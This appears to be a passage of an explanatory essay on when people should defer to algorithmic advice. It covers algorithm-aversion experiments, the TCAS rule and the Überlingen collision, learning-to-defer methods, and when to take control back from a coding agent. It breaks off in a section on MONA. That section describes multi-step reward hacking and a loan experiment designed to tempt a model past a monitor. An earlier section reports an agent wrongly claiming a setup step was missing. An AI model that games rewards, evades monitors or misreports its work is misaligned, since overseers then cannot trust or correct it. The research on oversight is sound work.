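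Participants also thought that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes. That may be true in general, but it was a poor reason to choose their own predictions here, because they got no feedback during the paid predictions, and the airline task had only one paid prediction.

The aversion was only partial. In the larger airline study, among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction, 55% of those who had seen it perform still chose it, compared with 63% of those who hadn't. The results fit those of Logg and colleagues better than the two papers' titles suggest. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing anyone the model's past performance, 66% of people chose the model over themselves and 88% chose it over another participant.

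### When an error should change your mind

It was reasonable for people who saw the airline model's predictions to lose some confidence in it. The model got six of the 50 states exactly right. People who had seen no predictions expected it to get 30, and those who had seen them expected 15, which was still much too high.

How much less weight they should have given it depends on the size of both parties' errors. If the errors are independent and neither party leans consistently in one direction, the best weight for the model is

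h² / (h² + m²)

where h is the person's typical error and m is the model's. Take a person who is typically off by 8.3 ranks and expects the model to be off by one. They should give the model a weight of 0.99. When they learn that it is off by 4.4, they should reduce the weight to 0.78. If the errors overlap, which is likely because both used the same facts, the model deserves more than this.

So seeing the model's errors justified giving it somewhat less weight, but it didn't justify giving it no weight, as people do when they choose their own predictions. A person who did that would be off by 8.3 ranks instead of 4.4. In the study, relying on one's own predictions earned an average of 30 cents, and relying on the model earned 49.

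Abandoning an algorithm after one error can be right if the error suggests the algorithm is broken. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a fault makes the airline model guess at random. A random guess is off by about 17 ranks on average, and by 30 or more 17% of the time. Suppose the working model is off by that much only 0.5% of the time. If the first prediction you see is off by 30 ranks, the chance the model is working falls from 95% to 36%. The model's expected error rises from 5 ranks to about 12, so relying on your own predictions is now the better choice.

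It also helps to keep watching the model's predictions, because more evidence is easy to get. Suppose the working model gets within five ranks 70% of the time, while a random guess does so 21% of the time. If the next three predictions are all within five ranks, the chance that the model is working rises back to 96%.

People have some reason to be less forgiving of software than of each other, because a bug can affect every similar case until someone fixes it, whereas a person who made a careless slip may well get the next case right. But participants in the airline study saw ten predictions from the model with no sign of a fault, and those who also made their own predictions could see that the model was usually closer.

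### When the advice is far from the first estimate

Experiments on how far advice is from a person's first estimate come closest to testing surprise. In the two main papers, the advice supposedly came from other people, so the results may not apply fully to algorithms.

In a second experiment, Yaniv gave 48 students advice taken from earlier participants' answers. The computer picked answers that were near the student's own (24 years away on average), at a middle distance (50 years) or far away (94 years). The more accurate half of the students gave far advice about half as much weight as near advice, while the less accurate half showed no such pattern.

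| Students | Near advice | Intermediate advice | Far advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate half | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Less accurate half | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

Both policies look sensible. The more accurate students' first guesses were off by an average of 35 years, so when advice was 94 years away from their guess, most of the gap was probably the adviser's error. The less accurate students were off by an average of 64 years and had more to learn. Advice reduced their errors by 27%, compared with 6% for the more accurate students.

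A third experiment tested whether students could tell good surprising advice from bad. The computer set its advice a fixed number of years before or after each student's first guess, so that half of the advice pointed towards the true date and half pointed away from it. When the advice was 70–75 years from the first guess, the more accurate students gave it a weight of 0.27 if it pointed the right way and 0.18 if it pointed the wrong way. The less accurate students gave the good advice a weight of 0.29 and the bad advice a slightly higher weight of 0.34.

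This suggests that an overseer needs some knowledge of the subject to follow good surprising advice and reject bad. But even the more accurate students distinguished only weakly between the two, and mostly stuck to their own answers either way.

Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) point out in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* that testing three distances between an initial estimate and the advice is too few to show the full pattern. In their first experiment, 27 students estimated how far apart European capitals are. The students thought the advice came from someone who had ranked 7th out of 100 on the same task, but a computer had generated it by changing their own estimates by between 5% and 75%.

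When the advice was 5% away from their first answer, students kept that answer about 80% of the time. The weight of advice rose steeply as the distance grew and then fell slowly. Students used very near advice as confirmation, which made them more confident in their answers, but this boost disappeared once the advice was about 35–40% away. A second experiment, in which students estimated the calories in food, produced the same pattern.

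People give less weight to surprising advice, but it still changes their estimates more than advice close to what they already thought. Suppose you estimate a distance at 1,000 km. If you give advice of 1,200 km a weight of 0.4, you raise your estimate by 80 km. If you give advice of 1,750 km a weight of only 0.3, you raise it by 225 km. In both experiments by Schultze and colleagues, people changed their estimates more the further away the advice was, and *The Effect of Distance and External Cues on Advice Taking* reports the same result.

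Moving part of the way toward the advice makes sense when both estimates contain ordinary errors, but it works badly when the advice is either an insight or a malfunction. Suppose a program recommends ten times the usual dose of a drug. If the program has found something new, half of its dose may be too little to work, and if it has misplaced a decimal point, half is still five times too much. An overseer needs to find out which has happened instead of settling on a dose in between. Even trained people compromise with bad advice, as the doctors in the Imperial College simulation did.

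### What the meta-analyses found

*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined 163 studies that compared reactions to AI and to people. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), these covered 93 kinds of decision and more than 82,000 reactions. The researchers propose that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a person and the task doesn't need to be tailored to an individual. People tend to accept AI for detecting fraud, for example, but resist it for therapy and job interviews.

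The table shows average preferences when the researchers split the kinds of decision at the median on both factors. The numbers are differences measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d), and a positive number means people preferred AI.

| | AI seems more capable | AI seems less capable |
|---|---|---|
| Less need for personalisation | +0.20 | −0.70 |
| More need for personalisation | −0.36 | −0.40 |

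Results from different studies vary a lot around these averages. Even in the group where people preferred AI on average, the researchers expect 80% of similar studies to find a difference between −0.26 and +0.66, so quite a few would find aversion to AI.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed 440 effects from studies of consumers and found a small aversion to AI, with an average effect of −0.21. At that size, a randomly chosen reaction to AI would be more favourable than a randomly chosen reaction to a person about 44% of the time. The aversion was smaller in more realistic studies and close to zero in the most recent years. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, analysed 287 effects and also found a small and shrinking reluctance.

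In their review, Zehnle and colleagues found that people reacted worse to robots than to algorithms, whereas MIT reports that Qin and colleagues found the opposite in theirs. The two reviews included different studies, and people may react better to a restaurant robot than to a driverless car.

MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) reports that studies of people's attitudes found more favourable reactions to AI than studies of their behaviour. Someone who says they trust an AI may still not follow its advice, so a survey of overseers could overestimate how often they will follow it.

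These averages also don't show whether people's reactions were correct. A patient who prefers a doctor to an AI counts as averse whether the AI is less accurate than the doctor or more accurate. A decline in aversion doesn't mean that people have become better at judging advice, either. They may be right to resist AI less, because it has improved a great deal over the period, or they may have got used to it.

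### Getting people to accept advice

People are more willing to use an algorithm if they can change its answers. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict students' scores on a maths test. They told everyone that a statistical model's predictions were off by an average of 17.5 percentiles. When people had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to ten percentiles.

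How much people could adjust the model's predictions hardly affected whether they chose to use it. In a second study, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't adjust its predictions, compared with 71% when they could adjust them by up to five or ten percentiles and 68% when the limit was two. People with the two-percentile limit adjusted by only 1.3 percentiles on average. In both studies, people who could make adjustments predicted more accurately than people who couldn't, mainly because more of them used the model.

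In a third study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who could adjust the model were more satisfied with the process and more likely to choose an algorithm again after learning how well they had done. This matters because in the earlier experiments, seeing errors made people less willing to use an algorithm.

Letting people adjust a prediction by two percentiles is enough to make them feel involved, but it can't correct a serious malfunction. If the model puts a top student in the bottom tenth, moving the prediction by two percentiles leaves it almost as wrong. Limited adjustment therefore suits systems whose errors are mostly small. If a rare error could be disastrous, the overseer also needs the power to reject the recommendation.

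Other ways of encouraging people to use algorithms have a similar drawback. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 32 experiments and found that such interventions reduced aversion to algorithms by an average of 0.23 standard deviations. Changing the context in which people used the algorithm reduced it most, by 0.55. The approaches they consider promising include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms.

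Neither approach helps a person judge whether a particular recommendation is sound. Suppose 90% of an algorithm's surprising recommendations are good, and an intervention raises acceptance of good and bad ones alike from 50% to 70%. For every 100 recommendations, people then accept 18 more good ones and two more bad ones. That is an improvement if a bad recommendation does less than nine times as much harm as a good one does good. If it does more, the intervention makes things worse even though it reduces algorithm aversion.

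## The rule that pilots obey the collision-avoidance system

Airline pilots have much less freedom to ignore automated advice than people had in most advice-taking experiments. When the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) issues an instruction to climb or descend, international rules require the crew to follow it at once, even if an air traffic controller has just told them to do the opposite. The rule is in large part a response to a 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, in which one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller.

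### How TCAS picks a direction

TCAS sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. The delay before each reply gives the distance. TCAS uses the distance and the closing speed to estimate how soon the two aircraft will be closest. At high altitude, it warns the crew of the other aircraft about 48 seconds before that point. At about 35 seconds, if the aircraft are still on course to pass too close, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb, climb".

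*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how TCAS chooses an instruction. The system projects the result of a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to react, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft. It then selects the mildest instruction in that direction that gives enough distance. If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate over a data link so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

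A standard climb or descent is 1,500 feet per minute, and a crew that reacts as trained will move about 700 feet in 35 seconds. If two aircraft start at the same height, they pass about 1,400 feet apart when both crews obey, and about 700 feet apart when one obeys and the other stays level. But if one crew obeys and the other moves in the same direction, the aircraft may not separate at all, so doing the opposite of what TCAS advises is far more dangerous than ignoring it.

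### The collision over Überlingen

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators (BFU), reconstructs what happened. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 carrying cargo and a Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people were both flying at 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed at right angles. While his colleague rested, one controller in Zurich was handling both planes, as well as a delayed flight on another screen. His main telephone lines were switched off for maintenance. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to ring him, but couldn't get through.

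The controller noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, as its crew began to do so, TCAS instructed them to climb and the Boeing to descend. "It says climb," the Tupolev's copilot, who had no assigned duties on that flight, said. The captain replied, "He is guiding us down." The controller then repeated his instruction and told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left.

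The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. They reported their descent 13 seconds before the collision, but the controller was busy with the delayed flight and didn't hear them. The two aircraft descended at nearly the same rate, less than 100 feet apart in height, and collided at 34,890 feet. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

According to the BFU, the controller's instruction would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. TCAS would very probably have prevented it if both crews had obeyed its commands. The planes would probably have missed each other even if the Tupolev had stayed level, since the Boeing had descended about 1,100 feet by the time they collided.

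The captain's decision was reasonable given what he knew. A controller with a radar screen had urgently told him twice to descend. He had no direct sign that TCAS had told the other crew to descend too, and BFU suggests that he may not have known that TCAS normally coordinates its instructions to the two aircraft. The controller and TCAS looked like independent sources of advice, but only TCAS was also directing the other aircraft.

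### Contradictory rules and a flaw in the software

The rules in 2002 didn't make clear what he should do. The operating procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) said that nothing in them should stop pilots from using their best judgement to resolve a conflict, but a mostly technical ICAO document said that pilots must avoid manoeuvring against an advisory. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as one of the most important means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional instrument, yet it also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to TCAS. The Boeing crew's manual was clearer, telling pilots to follow an advisory immediately and never to manoeuvre against it.

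In January 2001, two Japanese airliners with 677 people on board had nearly collided after one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Late manoeuvres by both crews prevented the collision but injured 100 people, according to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025).

Three months after Überlingen, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS regardless of what a controller says. ICAO's procedures now require this. European investigators also found a flaw in the software. TCAS could reverse its instructions if a crew did the wrong thing, but not while the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude, as they had at Überlingen. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, counted eight more such cases in European airspace over the next five years.

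Version 7.1 of TCAS detects this situation and can reverse its instruction to the obedient crew once ten seconds have passed since the first advisory, provided at least four seconds remain. At Überlingen, it could have issued a climb instruction to the Boeing as early as 26 seconds before the collision. But Europe didn't require all large civil aircraft to have version 7.1 until December 2015, more than 13 years after the accident.

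The update also replaced an instruction that pilots misunderstood. "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" always meant to climb or descend more slowly, but some pilots climbed or descended faster. The new instruction is "level off, level off". For the rule of obedience to work, pilots must be able to understand instructions immediately, even when startled.

### The present rule

Under ICAO's procedures, pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or approaching ground take priority over it. Once a crew reports that they are following an advisory, the controller must not try to change their flight path. The European regulation on EUR-Lex (2025) makes TCAS or its successor compulsory on large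 aeroplanes and requires crews to operate it under set procedures.

American guidance adds an exception for a crew that can definitely see the aircraft that triggered the advisory and is sure of staying clear of it. The guidance, as quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, warns that a crew that doesn't respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation".

This exception is risky. The Tupolev's crew had seen the Boeing from about ten nautical miles away but couldn't tell that it was about to descend. Pilots can also misjudge another aircraft's height or motion, or look at the wrong aircraft. Seeing the other aircraft gives a pilot private information that can justify an override, but it's rarely enough to determine which way to go.

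Under ICAO's training guidance, pilots should begin the correct manoeuvre within five seconds. The Boeing's crew had practised this in a simulator, whereas the Tupolev's had studied the theory and trained on the ground in a real aircraft. EUROCONTROL now recommends regular simulator sessions with realistic, unannounced conflicts.

### How often pilots obey

When TCAS issues an advisory, the aircraft's transponder can send the details to radar stations on the ground. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, used these messages to check whether pilots followed the advisories. In 12 months and more than nine million flight hours in the busiest part of European airspace, they found 1,084 encounters with an advisory. That is about one for every 8,300 flight hours, so most pilots get very little practice outside a simulator.

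In *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA*, an article on the study, Drozdowski and Michalski report that pilots followed only 38% of the 1,176 first advisories scored, each of which lasted at least eight seconds. In 58% of cases, pilots didn't follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. The opposite responses alone made up 34%, according to *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, IFATCA's reminder to pilots and controllers.

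Timing explains part of this. A pilot who is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute and responds to "descend" exactly as trained needs about 11 seconds to reach the required descent rate, so a check after eight seconds would count the response as a failure. Some of the "opposite" responses may also be from aircraft that were still slowing their original climb or descent. After 12 seconds, pilots had flown more than two-thirds of the advisories correctly.

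But slow reactions don't explain the results for instructions to climb or descend, because pilots often failed to follow these properly however long the advisory lasted. FlightGlobal reports that compliance with them never exceeded 30%, and that up to 22% of responses were in the opposite direction. Michalski and Drozdowski also developed a second scoring method that allows for reaction time and the limits of normal acceleration, and still concluded that pilots often fly advisories incorrectly.

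Pilots report better compliance than the radar data show. In a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries by EUROCONTROL and the airline association IATA, they reported not following 15% of advisories, most often because they could see the other aircraft. A pilot who starts to climb too gently may sincerely remember having obeyed. Airlines can check this against their own flight recorders, which avoid the radar tracking system's limitation of updating only every four seconds. Neither source records why a pilot disobeyed, so an airline still has to ask.

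Obeying advisories seems to help, since aircraft ended up further apart vertically when pilots followed them correctly than when they didn't. Katz and colleagues estimate that passenger and cargo jets now have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, a rate nearly 100 times lower than in 1970. Better air traffic control and training account for much of the drop, so it doesn't show how much TCAS contributed.

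### ACAS X and advice that pilots find odd

Engineers wrote TCAS as a large set of if-then rules. As airspace became more crowded, TCAS produced more unnecessary alerts, but changing one rule to reduce them could affect safety in ways that were hard to predict. For its successor, ACAS X, engineers specified what the system should achieve and had a computer work out the best instruction for each situation.

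The method is called dynamic programming. In its standard form, it gives each possible instruction a in each situation s a value:

Q(s, a) = −c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

In this equation, c is the immediate penalty for the instruction, P is the probability that situation s′ follows, and the maximum is the value of the best instruction a′ available then. The sum covers every situation that might come next. The penalty is enormous for a collision and small for an alert, and "do nothing" is one of the options. The computer starts from the moment when the aircraft are closest and works backwards, storing the results in a table. In flight, the system has only estimates of the other aircraft's position and speed, so it averages each instruction's value over the likely possibilities and picks the instruction with the highest average.

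An optimiser can produce advice that is sound on average but strange to pilots, such as climbing through the other aircraft's altitude or reversing an instruction given seconds earlier. EUROCONTROL says that the designers aimed to reduce the number of such advisories, along with disruptive advisories when there was little danger. In dynamic programming, they can do this by adding a penalty for odd advice. Suppose the penalty is 10,000 points for a collision and five for crossing the other aircraft's altitude. If crossing would reduce the risk of a collision from 0.10% to 0.08%, it lowers the expected collision penalty by only two points, so the system doesn't recommend it. If crossing would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.5%, the reduction is 50 points, and the system recommends it.

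With a penalty like this, the system issues an odd instruction only when the estimated benefit is large, so the instruction is better evidence of a real need than it would be without the penalty. The estimate still depends on the model of how aircraft and pilots behave. The penalty can also make flying safer overall, even if it rules out the theoretically best manoeuvre. If an odd instruction would prevent 95% of collisions when always followed, but pilots follow it only 60% of the time, it prevents 57%. A more familiar instruction that would prevent 90%, and that pilots follow 80% of the time, prevents 72%.

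Developers tested ACAS X on huge numbers of simulated encounters because dangerous encounters are rare in real flights. ICAO accepted the version for large aircraft in 2022, and Europe approved it in March 2025. The following month, EUROCONTROL said it was unclear when the first equipped aircraft would fly in Europe.

### Should an authority replace your own reasons?

The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the classic argument for this kind of rule in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On Raz's view, an authority is legitimate if you would act better by following its instructions than by weighing the reasons yourself. Its instruction should then replace those reasons rather than be added to them. If an arbitrator has already considered both sides' arguments, a party who weighs them again alongside the verdict counts them twice. Linda Zagzebski extends this to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012).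 If you have good grounds to think that someone is more likely than you to reach the truth, the fact that they believe something should replace your own reasons about it. Lange rejects this view for AI.

BFU's argument for obeying TCAS is close to Raz's. BFU accepts that the pilot has the final say, but adds that he "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". The case of the Tupolev's captain shows what can go wrong when a person weighs up the reasons himself instead of obeying TCAS. The controller's urgency, his repeated instruction and his position at a radar screen were all reasons to descend, but they all came from one man who didn't know what TCAS had told either crew.

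Jennifer Lackey objects that someone who has set aside all their own reasons can't notice when an authority says something outrageous. Lackey's example is a believer whose trusted pastor says that women are inferior to men. The believer has plenty of evidence against this, but if the pastor's word replaces that evidence, the believer has no grounds left for rejecting the claim. Lackey thinks people should instead treat experts as advisers and weigh their opinions alongside the other evidence.

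One reply is that an outrageous statement can destroy your grounds for thinking the speaker is an authority. Lackey can answer that you can only recognise it as outrageous by using the reasons you were supposed to have set aside. Raz's better reply is that a mistake can be clear without being large. If you add up 30 numbers and only one has a decimal fraction, a whole-number total must be wrong, and you can see this without redoing the sum. But you may have to redo the sum to notice that a total is wrong by thousands. An authority's instructions could therefore bind you except when they are clearly wrong.

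A pilot can recognise an exception to the TCAS rule, such as a stall warning, without recalculating the other aircraft's path. Raz's argument about counting reasons twice also covers only the reasons that the authority has considered. TCAS can't detect a glider without a transponder, so a pilot who sees one directly above has a reason that TCAS hasn't taken into account.

This doesn't fully answer Lackey, because some serious errors aren't clear from the cockpit. But the aviation rule governs only what pilots do, so a pilot can think an advisory is wrong, obey it and report it after landing. Investigators can then study the recordings with more time and information than the crew had, which is how they found the flaw in the reversal logic. This approach finds errors that no pilot could have recognised in time, but only after the errors have put people in danger.

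### When such a rule is reasonable

TCAS has a narrow task. It gives a few simple instructions about vertical movement, and it gives none close to the ground or when its estimate of another aircraft's path is too uncertain. Captains don't have to rely on it for decisions about weather, fuel or where to land.

Engineers also tested the collision-avoidance system for years before pilots had to obey it. In early trials on scheduled flights, they put the display where only trained observers could see it, so they could compare the system's advice with what happened without influencing the pilots.

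The crew doesn't have time to check the advice. Each second of delay reduces vertical movement by about 25 feet, so ten seconds of discussion would lose 250 of the roughly 700 feet that a prompt response provides. Obeying unnecessarily usually does little harm, often just a brief climb and some disruption for the controller. Because the possible benefit is so much larger than the usual harm, following an advisory makes sense even if it is probably unnecessary.

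The strongest reason for a strict rule is that two crews who each use good judgement can still both climb or both descend. This reason applies directly only when both aircraft receive an advisory, and in 84% of the European encounters only one did. But a crew can't tell at the time whether the other aircraft has received one, so the rule has to cover both cases.

Few other systems that give surprising advice meet these conditions. A doctor who doubts an AI's sepsis dose can often consult a colleague first, nobody has reliably shown that such doses are better than the doctor's own, and the dose's safety doesn't depend on what another doctor chooses for a different patient. Requiring doctors to obey the AI would remove a useful check without preventing any coordination failure.

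## Training people and models when to defer

Pilots can follow a single rule because their collision-avoidance system has one narrow job. When an AI is better than its overseer on some cases and worse on others, the overseer needs a policy that varies with the case. A model can learn to decide which cases should go to a person and which to a machine, people can learn where a machine fails, and developers can train the machine to take only actions its overseer would approve in advance.

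### Dividing cases between a person and a machine

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced a method called learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly*. Here "defer" means that the machine hands a case to a person, though elsewhere in this subject it means that a person adopts the machine's answer. The method determines both kinds of deferral, because the machine's answer takes effect in every case it doesn't hand over.

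In rejection learning, an older approach, the model hands off every case where its confidence is low, regardless of who will receive it. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is bad at spotting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor who receives these cases is even worse at spotting them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

The best rule, which Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state for errors that all cost the same, is to hand over a case if

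P(expert is right | x) ≥ P(model's best answer is right | x)

where x is everything the model knows about the case. Three invented skin photographs show how it works.

| Photograph | Model's chance of being right | Doctor's chance of being right | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mole | 0.95 | 0.90 | model |
| Mole partly hidden by a scar | 0.60 | 0.85 | doctor |
| Mole without pigment | 0.60 | 0.50 | model |

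With equal numbers of each kind of photograph, the rule gets 80% right, compared with 75% for the doctor alone and 72% for the model alone. Rejection learning with a confidence cut-off of 0.7 would send both uncertain kinds to the doctor and get 77% right.

To learn the rule, a model needs past cases with both the correct answer and the expert's answer. Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the list of answers the model can give, and train it to minimise

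−log p(correct answer) − e · log p(defer)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to each option, and e is 1 if the expert got the case right and 0 if not. With enough data, each option's probability becomes proportional to its chance of being right. For the scarred mole, "defer" gets 0.85/1.85, or 46%, and the model's best answer gets 0.60/1.85, or 32%. Choosing the option with the highest probability therefore follows the rule.

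Expert answers are expensive, so Mozannar and Sontag also tested the method with few of them. They had 50,000 labelled photographs of objects without expert answers, and 5,000 with answers from a simulated expert based on real people's labels. They trained a second model to predict where the expert would go wrong and used its predictions in place of the missing answers. The combined system was right 96.3% of the time, compared with about 95.2% for the expert alone. The machine classified about half of the photographs itself and got 99.2% of those right.

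A combined system can be less fair than either of its parts. In one test, Mozannar and Sontag's classifier wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English at a rate 23 percentage points higher than other harmless tweets. The gap was 3 points for a simulated expert. It grew to 45 points when a system sent each tweet to whichever of the two seemed more confident, and Mozannar and Sontag's own method did not do significantly better.

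Learned allocation also hides disagreements, because only one party answers each case. A strange answer from the machine can take effect without a person having the chance to object. This lets insights through, but also malfunctions that occur in cases resembling the machine's past successes.

### When the expert or the model changes

An allocation rule learned from last year's cases depends on the person and the model being as accurate now as they were then, but people's accuracy can change within hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of cancer-free cases they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning.

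Mou and colleagues built a system that takes account of the time and of whether the expert's recent answers were right. They tested it on sequences of 50 photographs, with a simulated expert whose accuracy followed that of a real person who got much worse after about the 30th. The combined system was right 90.4% of the time with a fixed rule and 93.7% with the new system. The gains were smaller, at 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points, with two other simulated experts based on different people.

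Most of the gain came from knowing when this expert tends to tire, which the system had learned in training. It still got 93.3% when the researchers withheld all feedback about the expert's answers. A timetable could provide much of the same gain. Feedback helped more when the expert departed from the usual pattern, but it added only 0.58 points even when the expert's accuracy temporarily fell by 15 points.

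The system gets feedback on the expert's accuracy only from the cases it hands over. If it stops handing cases to a tired expert, it can't detect that the expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally handing over a case just to check.

The same gap in the feedback can make a system rely too much on a language model. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) had models answer each question 20 times and measured confidence by the share of answers that matched. Their system could accept the answer or send the question to an expert, and it received feedback on whether the model was right only if it sent the question.

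Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.25 for an expert's review, as in their experiments, and ignore any penalty for waiting for an expert. The system should then accept answers that are more than 75% likely to be right. If the true probability is 68%, there is a 31% chance that the first three answers experts review will all be right. A system that relies on the average so far will then accept every later answer and never get the feedback that would correct its estimate.

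Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using the lowest accuracy still plausible given the reviews so far. With their formula and 100,000 questions, a model would need 49 right answers in a row to pass the 75% threshold. Their analysis assumes the experts are always right, which was not true of the physicists whose answer key GPT-6 Astra corrected.

Their results also show why a good rule can stop working when the model is replaced. On medical questions, when all 20 answers matched, the larger model was right 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. At the 75% threshold, unanimous answers should therefore be accepted only from the larger model. Saketos and colleagues didn't test replacing a model, but their method assumes that a model's accuracy stays the same. Anyone who installs a new model should discard the old record and start again with frequent reviews, even if the new model is better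 overall.

### Teaching people where an AI fails

People can also learn when to defer. The grandmasters in the AlphaZero study practised on positions where the program was presumed to be right, but overseers also need practice on cases where the system is wrong.

In *Teaching Humans When to Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022) tested a way to teach people when to rely on an AI. Crowd workers answered questions with an AI's help, and each question required combining several facts. They first worked through examples chosen to represent different kinds of question, and wrote their own guidelines for when to rely on the AI. Workers who drew the right lessons did better afterwards. They may also have been more careful to begin with, so this comparison can't show how much the lessons helped.

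In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) used a program to find groups of cases where people trusted an AI too much or too little. A language model described each group, and people then practised on examples with feedback. This training made people about five percentage points more accurate at judging whether new, blurry street photographs contained a traffic light, but it didn't clearly help with a question-answering task. Telling untrained people when to rely on the AI made them slower and less accurate.

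The benefit can therefore carry over to new cases of the same kind, though not in every task. Neither experiment shows that it carries over to new kinds of cases, where people most need to know whether to trust a surprising recommendation.

Ordinary use is a slow way to learn where an AI fails. If an AI is wrong 5% of the time, a person who sees 20 random cases has a 36% chance of seeing no errors. A teacher therefore has to select failures deliberately. But if half the examples are failures, learners may come to think the AI is wrong half the time, so they also need to know the real error rate. They need new lessons when the AI changes, because an update can fix the failures they have learned to expect and introduce others.

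### When to take back control from an agent

When an agent works for hours on one project, its mistakes can affect its later work. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that tried to read a file from the wrong location after it had already found the right one. Later it reported that a setup step was missing, although it had inspected code that contained the step.

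Yan and colleagues model the rate of errors at time t as

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

where μ is the background rate, tᵢ is the time of each past error, and φ is the extra risk that an error adds, which fades with time. In their full model, checking by a person reduces this extra risk.

Suppose an agent makes 0.01 errors per hour in normal conditions, and each error raises that rate by 0.05, an increase that halves every hour. Each error costs $100. Putting a person in charge prevents all errors but costs an extra $3 per hour. The agent's errors normally cost $1 per hour, so it should work alone. Just after an error, the expected cost of letting it work alone rises to $6 per hour, so the person should take over. That cost would fall to $3.50 after one hour and $2.25 after two, so the person should hand back control between those times. If each handover also has a cost, control should switch less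 often.

To test whether past errors predict later ones, Yan and colleagues compared models with and without a memory of errors on two sets of agent records. In the first set, the memory improved predictions of when errors would occur in 78 held-out coding sessions, which contained 52 errors. The improvement was 10 units of log-likelihood, roughly equivalent to giving each actual error a 20% higher probability. The memory also improved predictions in the second set, which contained 9,017 decisions and 270 failures.

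This doesn't prove that one error causes the next, since a hard task can produce a run of unrelated errors. An overseer would have reason to take over either way, but if the task is the cause, correcting the first error won't prevent the others.

The researchers then used simulations to train a policy for switching control. In runs that began with the AI in charge, a person was in charge 0.9% of the time when past errors added half as much risk as in the standard setting, 46.4% in the standard setting, and 73.6% when errors added one and a half times as much risk. Raising the cost of human time from 75% to 125% of the standard level cut the human share from 76.0% to 13.7%.

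In runs that began with a person in charge, a policy without a memory of when errors had occurred scored worse than leaving the person in charge throughout. The policy with a memory scored better than both. No human supervisors took part, so the results don't show whether people could follow such a policy or whether their checking would reduce errors as much as it does in the model.

The model does suggest a better way to react to errors. An agent's recent error can be a good reason to take over, but that reason weakens if time passes without another error. In the algorithm-aversion experiments, people who saw an algorithm make mistakes often abandoned it even though it still performed better than they did.

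### Training an AI on foreseen approval

Developers can also change which recommendations reach the overseer. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If the reward is flawed, the system may learn to get a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want, which is called reward hacking. Reward hacking that takes several steps can be especially hard to catch, because each step may look harmless.

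Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to remove the incentive for such schemes. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses action i to maximise the total reward from that point on:

rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

MONA instead maximises

rᵢ + Aᵢ

where rᵢ is the immediate reward and Aᵢ is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The overseer scores each action without seeing its results, and rewards for later actions have no effect on that score. An action that sets up a later trick therefore gains nothing from the trick's success. The system can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see why each step is worth taking.

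In one experiment, a language model first summarised invented loan applications. The summaries were supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then accepted or rejected each application after seeing only its summary.

The researchers deliberately biased the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the "correct" decision. The best legitimate clue, whether income exceeded expenses, predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision scored +1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

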